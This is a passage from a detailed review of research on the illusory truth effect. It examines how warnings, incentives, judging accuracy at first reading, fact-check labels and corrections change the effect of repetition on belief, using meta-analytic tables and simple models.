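To find out what the warning changed, Calio fitted a simplified version of the fluency-first model, in which only repeated statements can seem true because of their fluency. The model had eight adjustable values and fitted the sixteen observed shares of "true" answers well (p = 0.215). The warning significantly lowered F, the probability of relying on fluency, but did not significantly change K (knowledge) or G (guessing).

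For example, suppose that people know nothing about a statement and call it true half the time when it is new. If F is 0.2, they call it true 60% of the time when it is repeated. A warning that lowers F to 0.1 reduces this to 55%, while the new statement stays at 50%. In this example, warned readers rely less often on how easy the repeated statement feels, but their knowledge and the way they guess stay the same.

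The dispute over whether knowledge or fluency comes first matters little for this result. In Calio's model, and in a knowledge-first model that also sets F to zero for new statements, the answers to new statements determine K and G. A warning that changes only the answers to repeated statements must therefore appear as a change in F. As with Schmidt and Heck's estimates, the change in F probably means that people gave the feeling of ease a different weight, here a smaller one.

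The warning also seemed to help more with some statements than with others. With F falling from 0.2 to 0.1, G at 0.5, and K at 0.6 for easy statements and 0 for hard ones, the model predicts that the repetition effect should shrink by 8 points for easy falsehoods, 5 for hard statements of either kind and 2 for easy truths. In Calio's data, the reduction was largest for easy falsehoods and somewhat larger for hard truths than for easy ones, but there was no appreciable reduction for hard falsehoods. Calio presents these differences as descriptive, and a sample of 167 people gives imprecise estimates of four separate effects. If the warning really did not help with hard falsehoods, that is unfortunate, because readers most need warnings about false claims they cannot check.

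Lists of isolated sentences give warned readers no other cue to use in place of familiarity. In a conference talk, *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets*, Nadarevic and Ziegler therefore moved the experiment to a simulated Twitter feed, where the apparent sources differed in credibility and readers could rely more on those. The truth effect was again smaller in the warned group than in the control group, but it did not disappear. Both groups took source credibility into account, but the warned group did so no more than the control group. The warning seems to have led people to discount repetition but not to look for better evidence.

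None of these experiments explained the effect to some participants before exposure and to others before the test, so we can only guess from separate studies how well an early explanation works. Telling participants before exposure that some claims were false roughly halved the effect, as did explaining the effect before the test and offering a prize. These two approaches probably work through different processes, since the first changes how people read a claim and the second changes how they judge it. Combining them might therefore reduce the effect further.

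### The null result in the meta-analysis

Ye and colleagues found no benefit from warnings across the literature. They recorded whether participants had been told that statements might be false, separately for the exposure and test phases, and compared the effects.

| When the warning came | Warned: number of effects | Warned: g (95% interval) | Not warned: number of effects | Not warned: g (95% interval) | Effects with missing information |
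|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 163 | 0.34 (0.25–0.43) | 41 | 0.44 (0.32–0.57) | 162 |
| Before test | 66 | 0.38 (0.27–0.48) | 41 | 0.37 (0.26–0.49) | 259 |

Neither difference was significant after adjustment for other features of the studies. The result for warnings before the test agrees with Jalbert and colleagues, who found no benefit from a simple notice at that stage. It provides little evidence about warnings that explain the effect, because Ye and colleagues excluded studies that tried to reduce the effect with an intervention. That probably excluded most warnings of the kind Nadarevic and Aßfalg used.

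The result for warnings before exposure is too imprecise to contradict the experiments by Jalbert and colleagues, although it seems to. If we treat the two averages as independent, their difference of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.25. A warning that halved an effect of 0.44 would produce a difference of 0.22, which is inside that interval. The data are therefore compatible with a warning that has no effect and, barely, with one as strong as in those experiments.

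Poor reporting is one reason for the imprecision. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether participants had been warned before exposure for 44% of the effects, or before the test for 71%. The first version of their article pooled warnings from both phases. A reviewer in the accompanying *Peer Review File* objected that the timing is probably critical, and that treating an unreported warning as no warning could put studies in the wrong group. In the published version, Ye and colleagues separated the phases, recorded unclear cases as missing, and estimated the missing values from each study's other features. This keeps those studies in the analysis, but it cannot establish whether their participants were warned.

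The grouping causes a further difficulty, because Ye and colleagues counted a study as warned before exposure if it attached signs of truth or falsehood, such as labels, to individual statements. The effect was 0.70 in 33 cases with signs that a statement was true, and −0.18 in 40 cases with signs that it was false. If all 73 belong to the warned group and each effect counts equally, they average about 0.22, and the remaining 90 warned effects must average about 0.44, the same as the unwarned ones. This calculation is crude, because a meta-analysis gives precise studies more weight. Still, it suggests that the small advantage of the warned group in the table may come from signs on individual statements, and that general notices had no visible benefit across the literature.

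Ye and colleagues suggest that explicit warnings overlap with other hints that some statements may be false. In many experiments, participants judge truth at the first reading, which is one such hint. A further warning would add little for them. Ye and colleagues did not count this task as a warning, so a study could appear in the unwarned group even though the task had alerted all its participants. Jalbert and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants only to read the claims, which gave their unwarned group no particular reason to expect falsehoods.

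The experiments are better evidence than the meta-analysis on whether an early warning can work, because Jalbert and colleagues randomly assigned participants and kept the statements and the task the same, while the studies in the meta-analysis differ in many ways besides the warning. But participants in the experiments read passively, and even with an early warning the effect was 0.68, far larger than Ye and colleagues' overall average of 0.37. A warning may do less when people are busy rating how interesting a statement is, or when the effect is smaller to begin with. An early warning probably reduces the illusory truth effect in otherwise unsuspecting readers, but the size of the benefit in other settings is uncertain.

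Laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect only modestly, even though 80% of the 204 effects for which Ye and colleagues could classify the early instructions came from warned participants. If warnings always halved the effect, the average would be far too low for ordinary life, but the average for unwarned participants was only 0.44. The underestimate could be larger if the unwarned studies contained hints that nobody recorded.

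### Why a warned reader can still be wrong

None of the warnings in these experiments eliminated the illusory truth effect, partly because readers cannot tell how much of a claim's apparent truth comes from repetition.

Experiments on rhyme show the contrast, because readers can see what makes a rhyming saying easy to process. In a study that Calio describes, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh asked people to judge the accuracy of unfamiliar sayings. People found rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", more accurate than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The difference disappeared when McGlone and Tofighbakhsh told participants to judge the content and ignore its poetic quality. Readers can imagine a saying without its rhyme, but they cannot reread a familiar claim as if for the first time.

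Warnings against other errors of judgment have had mixed success too, according to Calio's review. In several studies, warnings failed to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. Simple warnings also failed against outcome bias, which makes people judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. But warnings can sometimes eliminate the misinformation effect, in which misleading information received after an event distorts people's memory of it. The most successful ones tell participants about the false information and explain why the researchers introduced it. These participants can try to set aside a particular piece of information, whereas with hindsight and repetition they have to remove an influence from their own judgment without knowing its size.

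A correction for repetition can be right on average and still be wrong for each claim. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader's first impression of two repeated claims is 4.4 on a truth scale from 1 to 6. Repetition added 0.8 points to the first and 0.2 to the second, so the reader would have rated them 3.6 and 4.2 without it. If the reader knows that repetition usually adds about half a point and subtracts 0.5 from each, both ratings become 3.9. This removes the illusory truth effect on average, but the first claim is still rated 0.3 points too high and the second is now 0.3 points too low.

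In practice, readers are likely to subtract too little because, as Mattavelli and colleagues describe, people tend to underestimate the influence of repetition. Readers must also recognise a claim as repeated before they can correct for it. If repetition adds half a point and a reader fails to recognise three repeated claims in ten, an average of 0.15 points remains even if the reader corrects the other seven perfectly. Nadarevic and Aßfalg found no evidence that warned participants overcorrect by discounting familiar claims too heavily.

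Ignoring the feeling of ease altogether would not be a good solution either. Jalbert and colleagues list five things that people consider when judging a claim:

- whether it fits what they already believe
- whether it is consistent with itself
- whether the source is credible
- whether other people believe it
- whether there is evidence for it

Claims that do well on any of these also tend to be easier to process, so ease is some evidence of truth. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* makes the same point and adds that people are insensitive to where the feeling of ease comes from. A warned reader who ignored ease completely would remove the effect of repetition but also lose this evidence. It may therefore be partly sensible that participants in these experiments still relied on ease to some extent.

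Warnings cannot be reserved for the people who need them most, because current tests cannot identify those people. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect’s reliability and test–retest stability*, measured the effect in 166 volunteers twice, about a week apart. In Calio's dissertation, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.04, so a person's first score was practically useless for predicting the second. A second experiment, with 116 students, gave a correlation of 0.12. Calio and colleagues think the scores are probably too noisy to reveal any stable differences between people that may exist.

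The same problem affects the finding that need for cognition is related to the effect only in people who received no warning. Calio and colleagues reported that, among these people, those with higher scores were more susceptible, which would mean that warnings matter more for people who like to think hard. The relationship was not significant in a second experiment.

### Paying and urging people to be accurate

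People may not bother to correct their judgments when nothing depends on them. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, tested this by attaching a payment to every truth judgment in an otherwise standard experiment. Payment did not reduce the illusory truth effect. They had reason to expect that it would, because payment slightly reduces several other biases, mostly by making people rely less on intuition and superficial cues, and familiarity is one such cue.

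Calio's prizes provide less direct evidence for the same conclusion. Warned participants could win money for accuracy and still showed half of the effect, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to be the only reason warnings fail to remove it. However, the incentive was weak, because ten €30 prizes among 167 people average about €1.80 each, and most participants could expect to win nothing. Schmidt and Heck's larger bonuses did not remove the effect either.

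In a 1994 experiment that Calio describes, Boehm tried to motivate participants without money. Half of them learned that they would have to justify their answers to a group of their peers. Boehm expected this to make them process the statements more deeply and so reduce the illusory truth effect, but found no difference.

These studies used mostly obscure statements, which extra effort can do little to help people judge. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a thesis from Vanderbilt University, is more informative because it used false claims about commonly known things. It draws on the MODE model, in which people judge deliberately when they have both the motivation and the opportunity. The 668 participants had the opportunity because they knew enough to reject most of the claims, and half of them also received instructions meant to motivate them. Under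 this model, the half who received the instructions should have rated the repeated falsehoods as less accurate than the control group did.

Instructions to be careful made no detectable difference, and both groups rated repeated falsehoods as more accurate than new ones. A large benefit would probably have been detected with 668 people. The instruction might have been too weak, since the thesis concludes only that this particular cue was insufficient. Still, the result fits the other failures. An appeal to be careful does not tell people what is distorting their judgment, whereas Calio's warning, which did reduce the effect, named repetition as the cause and asked people to resist it.

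## Judging accuracy at the first reading

Some researchers have asked participants to rate the truth of each statement at the first reading, in place of a usual exposure task such as rating interest. People can rate interest without wondering whether a statement is true, and they can go on reading as before when urged to be accurate, but having to judge the truth of every statement changes how they read. The statements and the later test stay the same, yet the illusory truth effect shrinks more than it did with the warnings.

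Ye and colleagues grouped the effects in their meta-analysis by what participants did in the exposure phase.

| Task in the exposure phase | Number of effects | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging truth | 78 | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) |
| Unrelated task, such as rating interest | 213 | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50) |
| Passive reading or listening | 73 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.60) |

With other features of the studies held constant, the effect was 0.32 smaller after truth judgments than after unrelated tasks, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.47. Experiments that randomly assign people to one task or the other give firmer evidence than these averages.

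### Facts that readers know and facts they do not

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, ran four such experiments. In the exposure phase of each, one group rated statements for interest and the other rated them for truth. Brashier and colleagues call the truth-rating task an accuracy focus, and compare participants who do it to fact checkers who consult their own memory. Everyone read beforehand that some statements were false, so any benefit of the accuracy focus is in addition to the effect of a simple warning. In the test phase, both groups judged the truth of the statements they had rated and an equal number of new ones.

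The analysis covered only false statements. Some contradicted well-known facts ("The fastest land animal is the leopard"), and others concerned obscure ones ("The twenty-first U.S. president was Garfield"). The first experiment used only well-known facts and tested online workers, while the other three tested students at Duke University on both kinds. In the second, facts were classed as known or unknown by recall rates in an earlier sample, which averaged 58% for known facts and 1% for unknown ones. In the third and fourth, a multiple-choice quiz at the end showed what each student knew. In the fourth, the test came two days after exposure.

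The table shows how much repetition changed judgments of the falsehoods (repeated minus new).

| Experiment | Participants | Known, after interest ratings | Known, after truth ratings | Unknown, after interest ratings | Unknown, after truth ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scale 1 to 6) | 103 | +0.16 | −0.05 | – | – |
| 2 (share called true) | 99 | +10 points | −3 points | +12 points | +5 points |
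| 3 (scale 1 to 6) | 68 | +0.29 | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| 4 (scale 1 to 6, two days later) | 89 | +0.20 | −0.09 | +0.14 | +0.17 |

All the increases were statistically significant, and none of the decreases were. When people rated how interesting statements were at the first reading, they later rated repeated falsehoods as truer even if they knew the correct facts, but when they rated truth at the first reading, they did so only for falsehoods about things they did not know.

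A null result from a group of 33 to 51 people is weak evidence by itself, but the four results agree. Across the three experiments that used a six-point scale, repetition changed the rated truth of known falsehoods by an average of about −0.07 when people had first rated the statements for truth, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.01. That interval excludes even the smallest rise after interest ratings, which was 0.16.

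The third and fourth experiments gave the quiz after the repeated reading, so they have the sorting problem that Fazio later avoided by measuring knowledge first, and they may overstate the effect for unknown falsehoods. This problem cannot explain the main finding, because the first two experiments classified statements by an earlier sample's knowledge and also found no rise in perceived truth for known falsehoods after truth ratings.

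Longer reading does not explain the benefit either. In the first experiment, participants took an average of 5.63 seconds to rate a statement's truth and 4.09 seconds to rate its interest. If the extra time explained the benefit, it should have helped as much with obscure statements as with familiar ones. Brashier and colleagues point to Unkelbach and Rom's finding that the illusory truth effect is larger when people relate a statement to their own lives than when they note where it appears on the screen. On this evidence, thinking harder about a claim helps when people are thinking about whether it is true.

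### Headlines and invented brands

Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, repeated the comparison with true and false news headlines. Participants rated 16 headlines for interest or truthfulness, then judged the accuracy of those and 16 new ones. In two experiments, with 172 and 403 people in the analysis, repetition raised perceived accuracy by 0.33 and 0.38 standard deviations after interest ratings. After truthfulness ratings, the increases were 0.10 and 0.13, and neither was significant.

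The difference between the tasks was significant only in the larger experiment. In that experiment, repetition raised the rating of false headlines by 0.21 on a four-point scale after interest ratings and by 0.01 after truthfulness ratings. For true headlines the rises were 0.15 and 0.07. The difference between the tasks was therefore larger for false headlines than for true ones, but the researchers had not predicted this result and it only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

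People who follow the news can check some headlines against what they already know. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, made such checks much harder by writing product claims for invented brands, such as the claim that the nutrients in a product by "Blofensir" help to reduce tiredness. They labelled each claim as advertising or as the result of a scientific study, or gave no source. Advertising made up 20% of the claims for half of the participants and 60% for the other half.

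In the first experiment, 527 people read 60 claims, did arithmetic for about a minute, then rated the truth of those claims and 60 new ones. Repeated claims seemed truer at both levels of advertising. In the second, 519 people rated the truth of the claims on the first reading. They later gave repeated and new claims similar ratings at both levels, although the sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. The two experiments drew separate samples from the same online panel, so people were not randomly assigned to reading or rating. Brashier and colleagues did assign people at random, which makes their comparison between the tasks cleaner.

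These results conflict on whether judging truth first helps when people know nothing about the topic. It removed the effect for statements about Blofensir, which nobody knows anything about, but not for the obscure facts in the experiments by Brashier and colleagues. The meta-analysis supports Bell and colleagues, because the pooled effect after truth judgments was only 0.10 even though most researchers in this field choose statements that participants cannot check. In the second experiment by Brashier and colleagues, too, the rise for obscure falsehoods fell from 12 points to 5. An accuracy focus therefore seems to give some short-lived protection even to readers who lack the relevant knowledge, though its size varies considerably between studies.

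### How long the protection lasts

Ye and colleagues write that the benefit of judging truth first disappears after about two days, and they cite two papers. The first, by Brashier and colleagues, does not support the claim, because in its fourth experiment repetition still did not raise participants' ratings of known falsehoods after two days. The second, by Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2025), concerns how recognising a statement affects judgments of its truth.

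The older experiment by the same two researchers is better evidence of fading, because the effect was absent after ten minutes but clear after a week. The original 1977 study also supports fading, since it found the effect even though participants had judged truth two weeks earlier.

These findings may be consistent, because the studies used different kinds of statements. Nadarevic and Erdfelder's 2014 experiment used ambiguous statements, about which participants knew little, and the benefit was gone within a week. Brashier and colleagues found that the benefit for known falsehoods lasted two days, the longest delay they tested. The pooled figure of 0.10 combines tests given within minutes with tests given weeks later, so it may understate the benefit shortly after reading and overstate it later.

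### What the first judgment leaves in memory

Researchers have three main explanations for the benefit:

- **Early retrieval.** Asked whether the leopard is the fastest land animal, the reader thinks of the cheetah. The fact then comes to mind more easily when the claim returns.
- **Tagging.** The reader stores the claim with a mark such as "false" or "doubtful" and later relies on the mark instead of the feeling of ease.
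- **Repeating the answer.** The reader remembers having said "probably false" and says it again.

Ye and colleagues use referential theory to describe a version of tagging. Judging a claim false would create an inhibitory link between its concepts, which would later count against the claim. People who only read the claim, or rate its interest, may tacitly take it as true and so create ordinary supporting links.

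Repeating the answer would remove the effect for a simple reason. The first answer was a response to a new claim, so anyone who gives it again rates the repeated claim as if it were new. If repetition would otherwise add f to a rating, and readers remember and repeat their answers for a share m of the claims, then

average effect = f × (1 − m)

If f is 0.42, the pooled effect after unrelated tasks, an effect of 0.10 requires m to be about 0.76, which means participants would have to repeat about three in four answers. That is conceivable a few minutes after a short list but very unlikely after several weeks.

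The results of Brashier and colleagues count against this explanation. In their third experiment, the test followed immediately and used the same six-point scale, which made repeating an answer easiest. Yet ratings of unknown falsehoods rose by 0.15, about as much as after interest ratings, so m would have to be close to zero. In her dissertation, *Heuristics for Truth Across the Lifespan* (2018), Brashier switched one experiment to a true-or-false answer at the test because she worried that participants would stick to their first ratings. Calvillo and Smelter changed the scale between the two ratings for the same reason. The benefit remained after both changes, so people were not copying a number, but they could still have remembered judging a statement false.

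Early retrieval best explains why the benefit for known falsehoods was complete and lasting. It also explains why some other methods that Brashier reviews failed. Telling readers to consider their knowledge, letting them reread a text and printing its errors in red did not help, and she argues that none of these forces the reader to retrieve a specific fact. Older adults seem to retrieve such facts unprompted, since in Brashier's 2017 study they resisted repeated known falsehoods even after rating only how interesting the statements were.

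Retrieval cannot explain the result with invented brands, because readers had no facts about them to retrieve. Bell and colleagues favour tagging as the explanation. They tested it against the idea that people who judge truth learn how trustworthy the whole list is and treat repeated claims accordingly. If that idea were right, repetition should have lowered ratings when most claims were advertising, but it did not.

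Their evidence for tagging is weak. When participants had rated the claims for truth at first reading, those with an advertising label still received slightly lower ratings in the test phase than other repeated claims (p = 0.033), as would be expected if participants remembered doubting them. But the estimated effect was just as small when participants had only read the claims (p = 0.052), so the two experiments hardly differ on this point.

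Tagging a claim as doubtful and repeating an earlier answer are harder to separate, since both depend on memory of the first verdict and both predict that the benefit will fade. Ye and colleagues note that the benefit still fades after researchers control for whether participants remember the statements, so forgetting the statements does not fully explain the fading. Researchers could test the two explanations better by following individual claims. If the benefit comes from a mark of doubt, repetition should still raise ratings of the claims that a reader accepted the first time. If it comes from repeating answers, those ratings should stay the same. We cannot tell which happens from the averages that these studies report.

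These processes probably work together. Readers who know the relevant fact would retrieve it at the first reading and could use it again days later, while other readers would rely on a fading memory of what they decided.

### Claims phrased as questions

Mattavelli and colleagues found a much smaller effect for claims phrased as questions. Ye and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Calvillo and Harris in which repetition did not reliably raise belief in headlines phrased as questions. Question phrasing works without ratings, so it is easier to use outside the laboratory than asking people to rate the truth of every claim.

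A question contains the same concepts as the matching statement and is about as easy to read a second time. If links between concepts or ease of reading were enough to produce the illusory truth effect, the two forms should have similar effects. But a question does not assert its content, so readers have less reason to tacitly accept it as true, and some will try to answer it. Trying to answer resembles focusing on accuracy, but this explanation is an interpretation, since a smaller effect for questions does not show what readers were thinking.

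A question that puts a claim in doubt may protect the reader, but one that takes the claim for granted can lead the reader to accept it without noticing. Brashier and colleagues describe a study in which people answered questions such as "In the biblical story, what was Joshua swallowed by?" although they knew that the whale swallowed Jonah. They overlooked the error more often when the type was easy to read.

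### Readers without the knowledge

Checking a claim against memory helps only if the reader knows something relevant. In the third experiment by Brashier and colleagues, students who rated truth gave new falsehoods an average of 2.44 when they knew the fact and 3.87 when they did not. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so they leaned towards believing obscure falsehoods on first reading. Focusing on accuracy would not correct this, even if it removed the whole effect of repetition. It can keep a mistaken first impression from growing stronger, but it may also preserve the mistake if readers later repeat their first answers.

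Checking takes time even for readers who know the facts. It adds a second and a half per statement, or about two and a half minutes per hundred. Brashier and colleagues recommend saving the effort for important decisions, such as large purchases and votes. In her dissertation, Brashier suggests a browser extension that would put an "is this true?" icon next to headlines, though she did not test one.

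According to a British Psychological Society article on the research, the experiments leave open whether looking up obscure claims in reference books or on the internet would protect readers from the effect when they don't know enough to judge the claims themselves.

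## Fact-check labels, corrections and distrusted sources

Readers who know too little to check a claim can rely on someone else's judgment. A fact-checker may label the claim, a newspaper may print a correction, or the claim may come from a known liar. Each of these is a veracity cue, a sign that a particular statement is true or false. A general warning, by contrast, makes readers doubt everything they read.

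Reading a claim with a cue that it is false makes the claim more familiar, which usually makes it seem truer, but also gives the reader a reason to reject it. The reader has to remember that reason for it to help, whereas familiarity affects later judgments without any effort.

### Statements from known liars

Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) studied this conflict in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief*. Participants heard statements from different speakers and learned that some told the truth and others lied. They later rated the truth of these statements and of new ones. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, and Mattavelli and colleagues both cite the study as evidence that repetition raises belief even in statements that people know have been labeled false.

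Begg and colleagues concluded that memory for the source and familiarity with the statement affect belief separately. A simple model shows what follows from this. Suppose readers remember the verdict on a claim with probability R and then answer accordingly. If they have forgotten it, they call the claim true with probability F, just as they would for any repeated claim. Then

P("true") for a claim marked false = (1 − R)F

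P("true") for a claim marked true = R + (1 − R)F

The difference between the two is R, so comparing honest with lying sources shows how often people remember the verdict.

The table shows what happens to a repeated claim that the reader once saw marked as false. It uses an F of 66%, Lesche and Stump's estimate for repeated statements in the Truth Effect Database.

| Share of verdicts remembered (R) | Marked claims called true | Compared with 51% for new claims |
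|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 15 points higher |
| 10% | 59% | 8 points higher |
| 23% | 51% | equal |
| 50% | 33% | 18 points lower |
| 80% | 13% | 38 points lower |

A reader who remembers about one verdict in four will believe marked claims no more than new ones. If further repetition raised F to 75%, the reader would need to remember about one in three. The same cue can therefore fail in one experiment and reverse the illusory truth effect in another, depending on how well participants remember it. Skurnik and colleagues note that dividing people's attention badly weakens their memory of where they encountered a claim but leaves their sense of familiarity intact.

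### Labels that readers forget

People also forget where they heard a claim faster than the claim stops feeling familiar, especially in old age. Skurnik and colleagues therefore reasoned that repeating a "false" label should help older people at first but harm them later.

In their first experiment, 32 adults aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86 read 36 health claims, such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel". Each claim stayed on the screen for five seconds, and then the word "true" or "false" appeared for 1.5 seconds. The researchers assigned these labels by rotation. All the claims were actually true, because the researchers did not want to teach anyone false medical information. Half of the claims appeared with their labels once and half three times. After 30 minutes or three days, participants saw the claims again among 18 new ones and answered "true", "false" or "new" to each.

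| Group and delay | Claims labelled false once, later called true | Claims labelled false three times, later called true |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, three days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, three days | 24% | 14% |

Extra labels still helped younger adults after three days. They helped older adults after half an hour but did harm after three days. Since the older adults benefited at first, they must have taken in the labels and then forgotten them.

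Skurnik and colleagues use this reversal to argue against a theory by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. In that theory, people first store everything they read as true and then need effort to tag any of it as false. Labeling a claim false three times should therefore make people more likely to attach the tag, and the tag should still be there three days later. The result counts against the theory only if the tags are permanent.

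The evidence for harm is weak. It comes from about 16 older adults at each delay, and the difference between 28% and 40% only just reached significance (p ≈ 0.03). Older adults who saw a label once made the same share of errors after three days as after 30 minutes, although their memory for those labels should have faded too.

Part of the difference also comes from recognition, because a participant who answers "new" cannot also answer "true". After three days, participants of both ages mistook 22% of the claims they had seen once for new, compared with 10% of those they had seen three times. If these averages apply to the older group, older participants called about 36% of the recognised claims true after one label and 44% after three, which reduces the gap from 12 points to 8. When Skurnik and colleagues repeated their analysis on recognised claims only, the results had the same direction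 and significance.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment had no group that read the claims without labels and did not measure what people believed beforehand. Skurnik and colleagues had picked claims that were not obviously true or false. If older adults would have accepted half of them without labels, accepting 40% after three labels is still an improvement. The experiment shows that three labels can be worse than one after a delay, but it did not test whether labeling a claim is worse than leaving it unlabeled.

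The second experiment is closer to how rumours spread, because people often meet a claim several times before anyone corrects it. The 51 younger and 31 older participants took the test after 20 minutes. For some, the first two showings of a repeated claim carried only question marks, and the label appeared at the third. Older adults in this group later called 35% of these false claims true, compared with 24% of the false claims they had seen only once, with a label. A single late label thus worked less well on an already familiar claim, at least in older adults. When the label accompanied every showing, repetition reduced errors for both age groups.

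### Verdicts that stay in view

Forgetting cannot be the whole problem, because people still respond to familiarity when the verdict is in front of them. In *Experiential fluency and declarative advice jointly inform judgments of truth*, Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018) gave participants advice about whether each statement was true, labelled it as highly valid, and kept it available during the judgment. In four experiments, ease of processing still affected how true the statements seemed.

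The two influences followed a linear pattern, meaning that people add them together:

rating = starting value + effect of advice + effect of ease

In an invented example, an unfamiliar statement without advice is rated 3.5 on a six-point truth scale, advice that it is false subtracts 1.5, and ease of processing adds 0.4. With the advice, a hard-to-process statement gets 2.0 and an easy one 2.4. If people simply followed good advice, both would get 2.0. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook assumed the same kind of addition for plausibility and repetition in their 2019 simulation. An additive pattern like this gives some support to the idea that people weigh knowledge and familiarity together.

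The example also shows why studies of labels can seem to contradict each other. A label can reduce belief by much more than repetition raises it, and repetition can still have its full effect among labelled claims. An easy statement with "false" advice gets 2.4, which is below the 3.5 for an unfamiliar statement without advice but above the 2.0 for an unfamiliar statement with the same advice.

In *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news* (2018), Pennycook, Cannon and Rand showed participants headlines in the format of Facebook posts. In one condition the fake headlines carried a tag that Facebook was using at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The tag modestly lowered belief in the fake headlines, but participants still rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, including headlines that went against their politics.

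Ye and colleagues contrast the "disputed" tag, which had little impact on the illusory truth effect, with more explicit labels such as "false", which eliminated it. The wording may partly explain the difference, since a disputed story can still be true. When fact-checkers can label only some false stories, readers may take the lack of a tag as a sign that a story has passed a check, so untagged false headlines seem more accurate than they would if no headline had a tag. Researchers call this the implied truth effect.

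### Signs of falsehood across many studies

Ye and colleagues compared effects from studies with and without cues in the exposure phase about whether statements were true. Without a cue, the illusory truth effect was 0.43 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.50). With a cue that the statement was false, it was −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.03), meaning that participants on average judged the marked statements as less true than new ones.

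Cues that a statement was true had a less certain influence. The effect with these cues was 0.70, but the difference from 0.43 disappeared under one of the assumptions about missing values. Readers who see no cue may already treat the statement as true, which would leave less for a positive cue to add.

The article also compares five kinds of cue. It gives g = −0.57 for qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that" and g = −1.12 for delayed feedback. These are differences from the no-cue condition, though the article presents them as if they were the sizes of the effect in studies with those cues. Ye, Attali and colleagues state in *Supplementary Information* that the figures are differences, and list the effects themselves separately.

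| Sign that a statement is false | Number of effects | Illusory truth effect, g (95% interval) | Difference from no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0.43 (0.36 to 0.50) | – |
| Label such as "false" | 5 | 0.27 (−0.03 to 0.57) | +0.04 |
| Qualifier such as "it is unlikely that" | 10 | 0.01 (−0.27 to 0.29) | −0.57 |
| Source known to be unreliable | 16 | −0.21 (−0.44 to 0.02) | −0.73 |
| Correction right after the participant's judgment | 2 | −0.58 (−1.12 to −0.04) | −0.91 |
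| Correction after the exposure phase | 7 | −0.90 (−1.31 to −0.50) | −1.12 |

The third column shows that a qualifier removes the illusory truth effect without reversing it, while delayed corrections reverse it strongly. The last column does not equal the third minus 0.43, probably because it comes from a model that holds other features of the studies constant. For labels, one column shows a small reduction and the other a tiny increase, an inconsistency one would expect with only five effects. The article counts seven effects for qualifiers, while the supplement has ten. Only the larger number brings the total to the 40 effects that the article reports for false cues. A reviewer noted this mismatch in the *Peer Review File*.

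Across 16 effects, participants rated statements from unreliable sources as slightly less true than new ones, not more, although the interval just includes zero. This doesn't agree with how Mattavelli and colleagues and Skurnik and colleagues cite Begg and colleagues. Ye and colleagues suggest that knowing a source's reliability helps only if people recall it when they judge, in which case both outcomes would be possible.

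Labels appear to be the weakest cue and delayed corrections the strongest, but the studies also differ in other ways. Some delayed corrections came at the start of the test phase, so participants had little time to forget them. The immediate corrections followed a truth judgment, which reduces the illusory truth effect even without a correction. The average for labels may also combine vague tags with explicit ones. Ye and colleagues advise caution because there are few effects of each kind.

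*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) supports the ranking with an experiment that varied only the timing of labels. People read true and false headlines with "true" and "false" tags that appeared just before, during or just after reading. A week later, the tags shown afterwards had reduced mistakes about which headlines were true by about a quarter, compared with about 9% for tags shown during reading and 6% for those shown before. A label's weakness therefore comes at least partly from when the reader sees it. One possible reason is that a verdict stands out more once readers have formed their own impression of a headline. The experiment measured how accurately people sorted headlines, not the difference between repeated and new ones, so its percentages cannot be compared with the values of g.

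The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues excluded cues shown during the test phase, so its averages do not apply to advice that stays in view. The averages also do not cover claims shown several times, as in the three-label condition that harmed older adults. Ye and colleagues had too few studies to examine combinations of features, so they could not test whether the reversal weakens as the delay grows, as it should if the model of remembered verdicts is right.

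### The fear that corrections backfire

A fact-checker normally has to state a false claim to correct it, which makes the claim more familiar. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) warned that many corrections repeat the false information or illustrate it with anecdotes and pictures, which makes people more likely to believe it later. They advised communicators to focus on making the true information as easy to process as possible. Psychologists call it a familiarity backfire effect when a correction leaves people believing the claim more than they would have without it.

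The experiments on older adults did much to spread this fear. The paper reporting them won the *Journal of Consumer Research*'s Best Article Award in 2008, and the University of Virginia (2008) described them as evidence that warning consumers about a false claim can increase their belief in it over time. The design doesn't support that conclusion, because demonstrating a backfire requires measuring what people believed before the correction or what similar people believe without one, and the experiments did neither.

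Briony Swire-Thompson, Ullrich Ecker and their colleagues have since run studies with such baselines. In *The role of familiarity in correcting inaccurate information*, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) asked younger and older adults how much they believed various myths and facts, then explained which were which. Belief in the myths fell after the explanations and partly recovered over the following weeks, but did not rise above its initial level. People over 65 retained the corrections less well, which agrees with the earlier finding about age. The effect of more detailed explanations lasted longer, whereas the labels that older adults forgot in 2005 were single words without explanation.

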